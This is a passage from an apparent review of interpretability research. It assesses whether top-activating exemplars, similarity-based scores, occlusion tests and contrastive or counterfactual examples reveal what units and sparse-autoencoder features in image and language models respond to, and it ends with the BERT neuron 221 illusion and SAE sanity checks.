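Top exemplars can also share incidental attributes. For example, the top exemplars of a unit that responds to feathers would probably show whole birds, beaks included. In a two-photograph test with extreme images, a participant who thought the unit responded to beaks would probably do nearly as well as one who thought it responded to feathers.

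### Less extreme test images

In the main experiment, the test photographs were even more extreme than those of Borowski and colleagues. The strongly activating ones came from roughly the top 200 of the more than one million images in ImageNet's training set. To see how much people understood about the rest of a unit's range, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme test photographs but kept the references at the extremes. They did this for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and for a version of it trained on the larger dataset.

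| Difficulty | Where the strongly activating photograph came from |
|---|---|
| Easy | the very top of the range |
| Medium | 99th percentile of activations |
| Hard | 95th percentile |
| Very hard | 85th percentile |

The weakly activating photograph moved up from the bottom of the range in the same way. The paper plots the accuracies without giving percentages, but describes a "drastic drop" between easy and medium. Accuracy fell further as the photographs became less extreme. With synthetic references, accuracy was close to chance on the medium task. The researchers did not test synthetic references on the harder tasks because accuracy with them had been fairly low even on the easy one. Units that people did well on in the easy task were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

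The medium task uses a photograph at the 99th percentile of activation. In a set of more than a million images, over 10,000 activate the unit more strongly than that photograph does, but the nine references all come from the top few hundred. People who had learned what the top examples have in common apparently could not apply it to images that still activated the unit unusually strongly.

One could object that the harder task is unfair. If a unit responds to one thing at the top of its range and to something else lower down, the references don't cover what the test measures. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the distribution of activations has a single peak and falls off smoothly, so they would expect the unit to behave similarly throughout. This evidence is fairly weak, because they show the distributions for 15 units of GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two models in the harder task,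 and a unit that responds to several features could also have a smooth distribution with one peak. Bricken and colleagues observe that polysemantic neurons often seem to have a single feature at the top of their range, which gives the objection some support.

Even if the objection is right, it is evidence against using top exemplars as explanations. Either people could not tell from the exemplars what the unit responds to, or the exemplars showed only part of it. In both cases, someone who has studied the exemplars will predict the unit's activations poorly on most inputs.

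### A similarity rule that does the same task

Experiments with people are expensive. The 2023 study cost about $12,000, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet alone would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a formula.

Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating references and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones. For a test photograph $q$, let $s(q, E)$ be its average similarity to the images in $E$. The similarity measure, DreamSim, comes from image models that other researchers adjusted to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike. The quantity

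$$D(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

is large if the photograph looks more like the strongly activating references. If $q^+$ is the photograph that really does activate the unit and $q^-$ is the other one, the formula gives the probability of a correct choice as

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[D(q^+) - D(q^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The constant $\alpha$ sets how confident the choice is, and the researchers chose it using 5 percent of the units from the human experiment. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs.

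Across units, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy in the earlier experiment. Only about 30 people had judged each unit, so random variation in their answers would have limited even an excellent measure to a correlation of about 0.82. Across models, the correlation was 0.98. The researchers then used the formula to select untested units, the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring in each of two models. The 236 new participants did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen units, and worst on the low-scoring ones.

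The formula only measures how much whole pictures look alike, so for the carton unit it would count resemblance to the cat as well as to the carton. Yet it predicts which units people will find easy almost as well as the data allow. People may still form hypotheses about what a unit responds to while they do the task, but they don't need to. A viewer could do well by judging which pictures look alike, without being able to say which part of the picture matters.

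The formula gave average scores between about 0.80 and 0.91 when applied to more than 70 million units in 835 image models. GoogLeNet scored highest, and models that classified images more accurately tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). Paying people to do the same survey would have cost more than a billion dollars.

The researchers also tracked one network's average score through training. The score was above chance even before training, when the units seemed to depend mostly on colour. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder for people to recognise. If so, a high score may often mean that a unit responds to something simple.

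An exploratory comparison found no systematic difference between a vision model's original units and SAE features. This is surprising because Bricken and colleagues found SAE features much more interpretable than the original units in a language model. One possible reason is that the formula, as applied here, uses only extreme images. A polysemantic unit whose top exemplars all show the same thing would already score well, leaving little for an SAE to improve.

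Dreyer and colleagues also propose automatic scores for exemplars and compared them with human judgement in user studies. Their "clarity" score estimates how easily a person can see a common theme in a set of exemplars. It concerns only the exemplars and involves no prediction about new inputs. Nine exemplars that each show a cat in a carton would presumably get a high clarity score.

### Finding the intruder among five texts

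The corresponding evidence for language models is newer and much smaller in scale. Paulo and Belrose adapted a task that researchers had used on lists of words. For each SAE feature, the rater sees five excerpts of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the *intruder*, activates a different feature instead. The rater has to find the intruder without a separate set of reference examples. Random guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time.

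The four activating excerpts all come from the same tenth, or *decile*, of the unit's range of activations, and the rater does not know which. This measures interpretability at every level of activation, whereas the two-photograph task usually tests only the highest activations.

The SAEs came from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Across 105 SAE features, people found the intruder 64 percent of the time, and 78 percent of the time when the excerpts came from the highest deciles. One third of the units had an accuracy above 80 percent, and one in seven were below 30 percent. (The 2025 preprint reported 65 percent for 56 units, and the same 78 percent for the highest deciles.)

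These percentages are hard to compare with those for images, because guessing succeeds more often with two options than with five. A rough correction assumes that a person either knows the answer or guesses at random. If $c$ is the chance rate, the share of trials on which the person knows the answer is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - c}{1 - c}$$

This converts the 92 percent from the first laboratory experiment with images to 0.84, and the roughly 80 percent among online workers to 0.60. For text, it gives 0.55 overall and about 0.73 in the highest deciles. So people seem to recognise strongly activating texts about as well as strongly activating images, though the tasks differ in other ways.

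The raters were the authors. They knew how the task worked and had long experience with SAE features. They could also remember earlier trials on the same unit, although they shuffled the units to reduce this. Each unit received only about 10 to 20 trials, for a total of between 1,000 and 2,100 judgements, compared with 76,000 in the main image study. Two raters agreed closely about which units were easy (correlation 0.87), but this comparison covered 40 units with three to five trials each. The image experiments suggest that expertise matters little, but this may not hold for reading fragments of text with highlighted tokens.

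The highlighting may help raters find the intruder without understanding the unit. In the activating excerpts, it marks the tokens on which the unit is active. The intruder has no such tokens, so Paulo and Belrose highlighted a similar number at random. If a unit always activates on verbs, a rater may notice that one excerpt has an odd word highlighted and choose it without considering what the other four mean.

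### Language models as raters

Paulo and Belrose also gave the task to language models. Across units, Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human raters' accuracy. People mostly did better than the model, which reassured the researchers because it suggests that the model was not succeeding through patterns people can't see. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found the intruder only 27 percent of the time.

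The researchers also tried a similarity rule for text, much like the one for images. It uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. In the preprint, scores from a small off-the-shelf embedding model had a correlation of only 0.48 with human accuracy. The researchers suspected that the model could not interpret the marks around the active tokens. After they trained a larger embedding model on excerpts that activate the same unit, the correlation rose to 0.78. Similarity is a good guide to human performance in text too, but the measure has to reflect which tokens activated the unit.

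Units for which people are good at finding intruders also tend to get labels that score well, at least on some tests. People's accuracy correlated at 0.77 with scores on a test in which a language model uses the label to judge highlighted tokens, and at 0.48 with scores on one in which it judges whole excerpts.

### Weak and strong activations of the same unit

Accuracy at finding the intruder was up to 20 percentage points lower in the bottom deciles than in the top ones, but stayed clearly above chance in every decile. For the most interpretable units, it stayed above 75 percent even for the weakest activations. Zimmermann and colleagues found a much steeper decline for images.

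The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. The image percentiles cover all images, including those that hardly affect the unit, whereas the text deciles cover only inputs that activate it. Zimmermann and colleagues also moved both test photographs towards the middle of the range, which made them harder to tell apart, while the intruder in the text task never activates the unit. They kept the reference images at the top of the range, so participants had to apply what they learned from those images to the rest of it. Raters in the text task did not have to do this, because they compared weakly activating excerpts with one another.

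Another experiment by Paulo and Belrose comes closer to that problem. All five excerpts activated the unit, but the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength. If a unit were simply on or off and responded to a single feature, strongly and weakly activating excerpts would look alike, and the intruder would be found only by chance, one time in five. Paulo and Belrose tested Llama 3.1 70B on 3,700 SAE features. When four excerpts came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, the model found the intruder 51 percent of the time. Most of the units therefore can't be both on-or-off and limited to one feature.

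In the reverse arrangement, where four excerpts activated the unit weakly and the intruder activated it strongly, accuracy fell to about 13 percent, below the chance rate of 20 percent. The strongly activating excerpt is probably the clearest example of what the unit responds to, so it looks the least out of place. For someone who learns about a unit from its top exemplars, the 51 percent accuracy matters more, because it means that texts that activate the unit weakly often look different from the ones they have seen.

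## Experiments on whether examples reveal the cause of an activation

A person who knows what activates a unit should be able to predict how its activation will change when part of an image is covered. The group behind the forced-choice study of InceptionV1 tested this on the same network in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* For each trial, they took a photograph that activated a unit very strongly and made two copies, each with a plain square hiding a different region. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants then picked the copy they thought activated the unit more strongly.

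### Covering part of a photograph

The square's sides were 40 percent as long as the picture's, so it hid about a sixth of the image. The researchers tested 18 units from nine layers and recruited 323 crowdworkers. The main results come from five groups of 50 workers who passed all the quality checks. One group saw no reference images. The other four each saw nine reference images that strongly activated the unit, which were real photographs, synthetic images, a mixture of both, or real photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch.

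Workers chose correctly 60 percent of the time without references and 66 to 68 percent of the time with them. The kind of reference made no significant difference. The references therefore had a utility of only 0.06 to 0.08, compared with about 0.4 for real images in the first forced-choice experiment.

In the experiment, optimised synthetic images revealed the cause of a unit's activation no better than real photographs did. Some researchers had expected them to do better because photographs usually show a dog's eyes together with the rest of its face, so they may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to, while an optimised image might contain only the cause.

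### Why the gain is so small

One reason is that people do fairly well on this task without references. Most photographs have an obvious main object, and hiding it usually lowers the activation. The researchers found that always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden gives the right answer 63 percent of the time. So does always choosing the copy in which the square hides the less varied patch, such as a piece of blue sky. When they decided what the main object was by a majority vote of three authors, the object rule reached 70 percent, which is more than the workers achieved with any references. (The comparison slightly favours the rule, because it pools three people's judgements.)

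The two copies also share their colours, their setting and most of their incidental attributes, so both resemble the references about equally. In forced choice between extremes, a participant can succeed by judging which photograph looks more like the references. For example, a participant might believe that the invented carton unit responds to cats, and then see two copies of a photograph of a cat in a carton. If one copy hides the carton and the other hides the cat, the participant will wrongly choose the one that hides the carton. If one hides the carton and the other hides only background, the cat is visible in both and the participant has to guess. The same participant would get about 90 percent right in forced choice between extremes.

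Participants in the occlusion task also had no weakly activating references, so they could not succeed by recognising what the unit does not respond to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this form of elimination helps in forced choice. They repeated the task for two of the nine models that Zimmermann and colleagues had compared, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range. These images contain almost no information about the unit, yet participants were right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, compared with about 83 and 80 percent when they saw strongly activating references. Elimination therefore explains some, but not most, of the improvement over chance in forced choice.

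Some of the difficulty comes from the occlusion task itself. Covering a patch often changes the activation only slightly, and workers did better when the difference between the two copies was larger. A square of fixed size can't hide a carton without hiding much of the cat inside it, and it can't remove a texture that fills the picture. Accuracy was no higher with the blurred references than with ordinary photographs, even though the blurring showed participants which patch mattered in every reference image. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the workers' errors, since two of the study's authors scored only 1 to 6 points higher on the same task.

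Workers' performance also varied widely between units. They did well on a few, including one that seems to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but were close to chance or just above it on most.

### Asking people to point

Colin and colleagues used a more direct test, in which people click where they expect a unit to respond in a new image. Participants first see nine exemplars, a synthetic image, and heatmaps of where the unit responds in each exemplar. The units are SAE features from six vision transformers. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the strongest spot scores 100.

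Median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, to 86 for a model trained on labelled images. People could therefore often find the right region, but they had heatmaps, which a plain set of exemplars lacks. A person who just clicks on the main object might also score above 50. Scores were higher for models whose features respond to small, confined regions (correlation 0.91, though across only six models). This is consistent with the occlusion results, because a feature spread over most of an image is hard to cover or point to.

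Other trials asked participants to describe the feature in words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was highest for DINOv2, at 3.68, although it had the lowest pointing score and participants' descriptions of its features agreed least. So people can be confident but wrong about what a set of exemplars means.

### Contrastive examples and FALCON

Covering part of an image shows whether a person already knows what caused the activation. Contrastive examples, such as a cat on a sofa shown next to nine cats in cartons, are meant to help people or models find the cause.

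Using such inputs to label units goes back at least to FALCON, a method Kalibhat and colleagues published in 2023. As *CoSy* (2024) describes it, FALCON crops the images that most activate a neuron and finds the five best-matching captions in a very large collection. It then extracts concepts from weakly activating images in the same way and deletes them from the candidate label.

Bouanani and colleagues credit FALCON with the idea but object to deleting concepts, because a concept may be partly relevant and removing it completely can make the label worse. They also note that only about 20 percent of neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable, so its developers focused on groups of neurons.

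### Subtracting what the two images share

Bouanani and colleagues replace deletion with a gradual form of subtraction, which they call Contrastive Semantic Projection. It relies on an embedding model that converts images and phrases into vectors of length 1, so that the inner product of two vectors measures how similar their contents are. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector for input $x$, $a(x)$ the unit's activation, and $\mu$ the unit's average activation over the probing dataset $X$. In these symbols, the similarity search described earlier picks the following contrastive example for each exemplar $x_k^+$:

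$$x_k^- = \underset{x\in X,\; a(x)<\mu}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x_k^+),\phi(x)\rangle$$

The method then subtracts from the exemplar's vector the part that points in the direction of the contrastive example:

$$v_k = \phi(x_k^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x_k^+),\phi(x_k^-)\rangle\,\phi(x_k^-)$$

The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. The method adds up the $v_k$, giving more weight to exemplars with higher activations, and chooses the phrase whose vector is most similar to the total.

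A simple linear model shows why this could work. Suppose an exemplar's vector is $\alpha\mathbf{c} + \beta\mathbf{f}$, where $\mathbf{c}$ stands for the true concept (carton) and $\mathbf{f}$ for something that accompanies it (cat). If the contrastive example shows only the cat, its vector is $\mathbf{f}$, and the subtraction gives

$$v_k = \alpha\,\mathbf{c} + (1-\gamma)\,\beta\,\mathbf{f} - \gamma\,\alpha\,\langle\mathbf{c},\mathbf{f}\rangle\,\mathbf{f}$$

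The published version is an approximation that leaves out the $\alpha$ in the last term. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.8$ and the similarity between the two concepts is 0.1. Without subtraction, "cat" scores 0.85 and "carton" 0.58, so the unit gets the wrong label. With $\gamma = 1$, "cat" falls to 0 and "carton" only to about 0.50.

The model assumes that the contrastive example contains none of the true concept. When that is false, the subtraction removes part of what the label should describe. For one SAE feature that responds to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat. Full subtraction removed most of what animals have in common, and the method chose "elephant tree", the name of a plant. With partial subtraction ($\gamma = 0.5$), it chose "African elephant". Bouanani and colleagues also warn that the method may mislabel units that respond only when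 two things appear together. If a unit responds only to cats in cartons, and its contrastive examples are cats without cartons, the label may be "carton".

### Results on photographs and skin lesions

Bouanani and colleagues first tested whether contrastive images help a vision-language model, which reads images and text, propose better labels. For each of 200 SAE features, the model saw a grid of nine exemplars, either alone or with a grid of nine contrastive images. With the contrastive images, 529 of 600 labels were distinct, compared with 390 without them. The labels also correlated better with activations for all but one of the models they tried, with the largest gain exceeding 18 percent. In one case, the exemplars showed women in various settings and the contrastive images showed mostly men. Adding the contrastive images shifted the labels from human activities to women.

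They then tested the subtraction by generating images from each chosen label and measuring how strongly those images activated the unit, as a percentage of its highest activation in the probing dataset. They compared their method with that of Dreyer and colleagues, which uses only exemplars. Both methods chose labels from the same list for 200 units per model.

| Units from | Exemplars only | With subtraction ($\gamma = 1$) |
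|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 35.3% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.2% | 34.4% |
| SAE with a fixed number of active units | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| Standard SAE | 29.0% | 34.7% |

The spiderweb neuron was among the successes. One of its five strongest examples showed a web without a spider, which is enough to rule out "spider", but the methods that used only examples still selected a kind of spider.

The gains were smaller on other measures. Subtraction helped most when labels were tested on images generated from them, a test that favours labels that are too narrow. The average correlation between label and activation, which also accounts for what the label misses, rose only from 0.233 to 0.242. A competing method that uses the whole activation range and no contrastive images reached 0.276, although it has the advantage of optimising something close to this correlation.

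In the medical test, Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 SAE features from a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They used a dataset of about 25,000 skin images, and GPT-5.2 proposed the labels. Adding labels written from exemplars alone to a basic list of eight diagnoses improved the correlation by 13 percent on average across labelling methods, compared with 35 percent for labels written with contrastive images. For one feature, several methods yielded the label "trichoscopic close-up", which describes the imaging technique, even though the contrastive images used the same technique. Only the subtraction method yielded "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

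Full subtraction did badly on the skin images, however. When there were only the eight diagnoses to choose from, its correlation was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for exemplars alone. The activating and contrastive images had an average similarity of 0.96, at which full subtraction leaves only $\sqrt{1-0.96^2} \approx 0.28$ of the vector's length, so it also removes much of the useful information. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and labels written from contrastive images, the method had the highest correlation, 0.253, but the best competitor reached 0.229 and the standard errors are about 0.02. The medical results are therefore promising but not firm evidence. They also show that the right value of $\gamma$ depends on the data, and Bouanani and colleagues have no general rule for choosing it.

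### How many examples, and how extreme

In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) varied the examples more systematically. They labelled SAE features from models of three kinds of image: computer-generated faces, microscope slides of head and neck tumours, and satellite photographs of Europe. GPT-4.1 wrote a label from the examples, then used it to judge up to 100 activating and 100 non-activating images that were not among the examples. The score is the F1-score of those judgements, averaged over features, and guessing is expected to score 50 percent. Differences of about one percentage point or less can arise by chance.

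Going from 1 example to 24 raised the score on every dataset, from 48.2 to 60.9 percent on faces, from 64.3 to 68.1 percent on tumour slides, and from 63.4 to 69.7 percent on satellite images. Most of the improvement came from the first eight examples.

The best activation range depended on the dataset. In the table, "top 10%" means the researchers chose randomly from the 10% of activating images with the highest activations, while "most extreme" means they took the images with the very highest activations.

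| Activating images used | Faces | Tumour slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Top 60% | 61.2 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| Top 50% | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Top 20% | 65.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| Top 10% | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Most extreme | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

Units are usually explained with their most extreme examples. On tumour slides and satellite images, these examples produced the worst labels in the table, scoring more than six points below those from the best broader sample. On faces, high activations helped, but the very highest produced slightly worse labels than a random choice from the top fifth.

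Meissen and colleagues suggest that the strongest activations in real data often come from outliers. For example, a feature for pale tissue staining may activate most strongly on an empty slide, because blank glass is as pale as possible. A reader who saw such slides as the top exemplars could easily conclude that the feature detects missing tissue. The faces come from a controlled generator, which produces few such outliers. Top exemplars also tend to resemble one another, which makes it harder to see which of their shared attributes matters. Choosing the most similar of the top exemplars did not help on either kind of real image.

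Results for text support the same conclusion. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a model to generate texts meant to activate a chosen SAE feature. For 31 percent of the 512 features tested, the best of eight generated texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 million tokens. Yet labels written from generated texts explained the features less well than labels written from real ones, probably in part because none of the eight texts activated the feature at all for 11 percent of the features.

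### Which non-activating examples help

Meissen and colleagues also varied the non-activating images they gave GPT-4.1 alongside the exemplars. They left these images out, chose them at random, or searched for similar real ones. They also generated counterfactual pairs of synthetic images, with the two images in each pair intended to differ only in the feature.

To make such a pair, they start from the model's internal representation $\mathbf{z}$ of an image and move it along the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}$ until the activation reaches a chosen value $a^*$:

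$$\mathbf{z}^* = \mathbf{z} + \frac{a^* - a(\mathbf{z})}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{v}$$

They do this once with a high target and once with a low one. An image generator then turns both representations into pictures. If the method works, the pictures might show the same face with and without glasses.

| Non-activating images | Faces | Tumour slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
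| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated counterfactual pairs | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Counterfactual pairs gave the best labels for faces but did worse than activating images alone on the other datasets. An image generator can remove a hat without changing the face, but it isn't clear what a picture of open water should become when the water is removed. The advantage on faces also depended on which model wrote the labels. With Qwen3-VL, a smaller open model, counterfactual pairs scored 64.7 and random images scored 66.9, both well above the 52.9 for activating images alone.

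Neither method was best for every feature. Choosing the better of the random and counterfactual labels for each face feature would raise the average to 72.1, although picking the higher of two noisy scores exaggerates the benefit. More than half of the 512 features scored below 75 percent with both methods.

The most surprising result from Meissen and colleagues is that labels were worse with similar real images than with random images or no non-activating images. This seems to contradict Bouanani and colleagues, who found that contrastive images helped. But they compared contrastive images only with having no non-activating images, so their results don't show that the similarity caused the improvement. Random images might have improved the labels too, as they did for Meissen and colleagues. The two groups also chose similar images differently. Bouanani and colleagues require the similar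 image to have a below-average activation. Meissen and colleagues move the exemplar's representation to a low activation and take the closest real image, but their published formula does not require that image to have a low activation. Some of their "non-activating" images may therefore have contained the feature. Meissen and colleagues' own explanation is that real images which differ from an exemplar only in the feature are rare.

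The test may also understate how much near misses help. It uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating images, and few of the non-activating ones will share the exemplars' incidental attributes. With the invented numbers for the carton unit, the label "cat" would have an F1-score of about 0.90 on such a balanced test but 0.17 on the whole dataset. A contrastive example that corrected the label to "carton" would therefore raise the balanced score only slightly.

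Meissen and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness and work it out algebraically. Suppose the unit detects its true concept with an F1-score of $\varphi$, and the proposed label is wrong but accompanies the true concept with probability $c$, in both directions. If the unit's errors are unrelated to that overlap, the label's precision and recall are both $c\varphi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,(c\varphi)(c\varphi)}{c\varphi + c\varphi} = c\varphi$$

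A score of 0.81 could mean that the label is right and the unit is a mediocre detector, or that the unit is an excellent detector of something else that overlaps heavily with the label.

To check their method, the researchers applied it to 14 facial attributes whose correct names they knew. The true names scored 88.2, labels written with counterfactual pairs 87.5, and labels written with random images 85.2. Most of the labels were right, but GPT-4.1 described the direction for dark hair as "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". The score was nearly as high as for the true names even though at least one label described the wrong attribute.

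### Contrastive examples shown to people

Bouanani, Meissen and their colleagues used models as the readers in these experiments. Unlike a person, a language model doesn't tire when comparing 48 images, and it may notice different things, so the results may not carry over to people. The researchers acknowledge that a label can score well on their measures and still be unintuitive.

Some studies use contrastive examples to test people's understanding. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators each received labels for 50 SAE features and chose which of two texts with similar meanings activated each feature. With labels from the best method, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 features. This shows that people can use a good label to tell an activating text from a similar one that doesn't activate the feature, but the annotators did not learn about the features from contrastive examples.

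Most evidence on contrastive examples as explanations comes from studies of classifiers' decisions. For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) trained a model to tell apart two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks. The two kinds differ in leg position, but the researchers also made colour a useful clue, and the model learned to use it. They asked 240 participants which attributes influenced the model's decisions.

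One group saw a grid of 50 images sorted by the model's output, from very certain of one animal, through unsure, to very certain of the other. Another saw counterfactual series, in which a generator changed an image step by step to alter the output. A third saw exemplars of concepts found automatically inside the model, with the relevant regions highlighted. The counterfactuals helped people identify some attributes more accurately, but overall they worked about as well as the sorted grid, which is much easier to produce. The concept exemplars did worse, but they were at a disadvantage because even the selected concepts were only weakly correlated with the model's output (0.21 to 0.34).

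*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes an earlier study by Cai and colleagues of a system that recognises drawings. Typical examples improved people's understanding of the system, but comparative examples did not.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test with people for units inside a network. The researchers used the two-photograph task with ResNet-50, testing neurons and units from a method that, like an SAE, separates mixed features. In one version, the weakly activating references came from the bottom of the range, as usual. In another, the researchers matched them in subject to the strongly activating ones, so a unit with monkeys among its top exemplars might also have monkeys among its weakly activating references.

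Accuracy hardly changed, going from 78.8 to 76.2 percent for neurons and from 83.5 to 85.1 percent for the separated units, with about 130 participants in each version. The researchers consider the matching only partly successful, because they still found trials that people could solve by subject alone. Even perfectly matched references should push accuracy in both directions, because they make elimination harder but give better information about the cause. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to keep the test photographs closely matched in subject and change only the references.

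## Documented cases of misleading examples

The carton unit is invented, but researchers have documented real units whose exemplars misled people or labelling models. The errors come from four sources:

- The probing dataset may contain only one of the kinds of input that activate the unit.
- The exemplars may come from too narrow a part of the activation range.
- The unit may be polysemantic, so that no simple description fits.
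- The reader, whether a person or a model, may see a pattern that isn't there or choose the wrong one of several.

### Neuron 221

The earliest of these cases concerns BERT, a language model from 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora (text collections) through the model. BERT adds a special marker to the start of each sentence, and researchers often use the marker's 768 activations in the last layer as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of the 768 as a neuron and looked at its top sentences. For neuron 221, three of the corpora gave these results:

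| Corpus | Sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They report a past event and begin with its date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Someone takes an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

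To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences. A pattern could be any property that at least three of the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Some sets held the top sentences for a neuron, some held the top sentences for a *random direction* (a mixture of all 768 neurons with randomly chosen weights), and others held sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

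| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Patterns among top sentences were also stronger, covering nearly seven of the ten sentences on average, compared with five in random sets. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora after the researchers merged those with the same meaning. This average is probably based on few neurons, because the 25 sets include only five to eight from each corpus.

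### Why the random directions matter most

There is no particular reason to expect an arbitrary mixture of neurons to stand for one concept, yet its top sentences looked as coherent as a neuron's. One can express the value of a pattern as evidence by comparing how often it appears in each case:

$$\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{neuron})}{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{random direction})} = \frac{0.80}{0.82} \approx 0.98$$

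A ratio of 1 would mean that finding a pattern doesn't help distinguish a neuron from an arbitrary mixture. With so few sets, neurons could actually be ahead by about 15 percentage points, but the ratio would still be only about 1.2.

Changing the corpus shows that a label can be too narrow for a unit that does have a meaning. The random directions are a more serious problem for exemplars, because they show that a coherent set of examples can appear where there may be no single meaning to find. BERT could represent concepts by mixtures of neurons, so a random direction may still pick up traces of real concepts. That would help explain the patterns, but it would not make any one pattern a correct description of the direction.

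### Three causes of the illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to narrow corpora. A simple classifier could usually tell from a sentence's 768 activations which corpus it came from, so the top sentences in different corpora had little in common to begin with. The top activations also differed in strength. For each neuron and pair of corpora, the researchers compared the ranges of the top ten activations, which overlapped only 38 percent of the time. In the other cases, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. Pooling two corpora would therefore often hide the disagreement, because the combined top ten would all come from one of them.

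Another cause is local clustering, meaning that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. If $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ are the lists of activations for two sentences, then for any direction $\mathbf{v}$

$$|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}'| \le \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'\rVert$$

For any direction, if one question about a song ranks near the top, very similar questions will too. The top examples then share a topic because they lie close together.

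To test this, the researchers compared how similar the top sentences were to each other with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two distributions overlapped by 0.026 when annotators had found a pattern and by 0.010 when they had not. The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are tiny. These results support clustering as one cause better than they support the researchers' conclusion that it is the main cause.

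A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. One Quora question about a word in a Dr. Dre song was a top exemplar for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 percent of Quora sentences filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. Outliers can also dominate image exemplars, as the empty microscope slide did. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 1 or 10 percent of sentences.

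The remaining cause is annotator error. Individual annotators found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction. In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern.

Some directions in BERT have a consistent meaning. The researchers divided each corpus into five groups by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. Within a single corpus, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora, though this is still far more than chance would produce. Most of the words were ones like "can", "is" and "that", which a person looking for a theme in ten sentences would probably ignore.

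### Tests on SAE features

Research on language models has largely moved from neurons to SAE features since then. No published study appears to have repeated the four-corpus comparison on SAE features, but several have tested parts of it.

The nearest equivalent of the random directions is in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each unit is, and a decoder, which holds the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$. The researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping one of these parts random or nearly random. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each unit from up to 15 top exemplars, and a separate copy used the label to judge 50 activating and 50 random texts.

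When the decoder's directions had to stay close to their random starting values, these judgements were 88 percent accurate, compared with 90 percent for an ordinary SAE. However, the encoder could still learn what each unit responds to. The SAE with a frozen random encoder is a closer parallel to the BERT result, because training could change only the threshold at which a unit becomes active. Only about 30 percent of its units scored above 70 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. Random units therefore produced convincing exemplars less often in this setting than in BERT, but still too often for a good score to prove that a unit is meaningful. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that even models with random weights can yield similar average scores.

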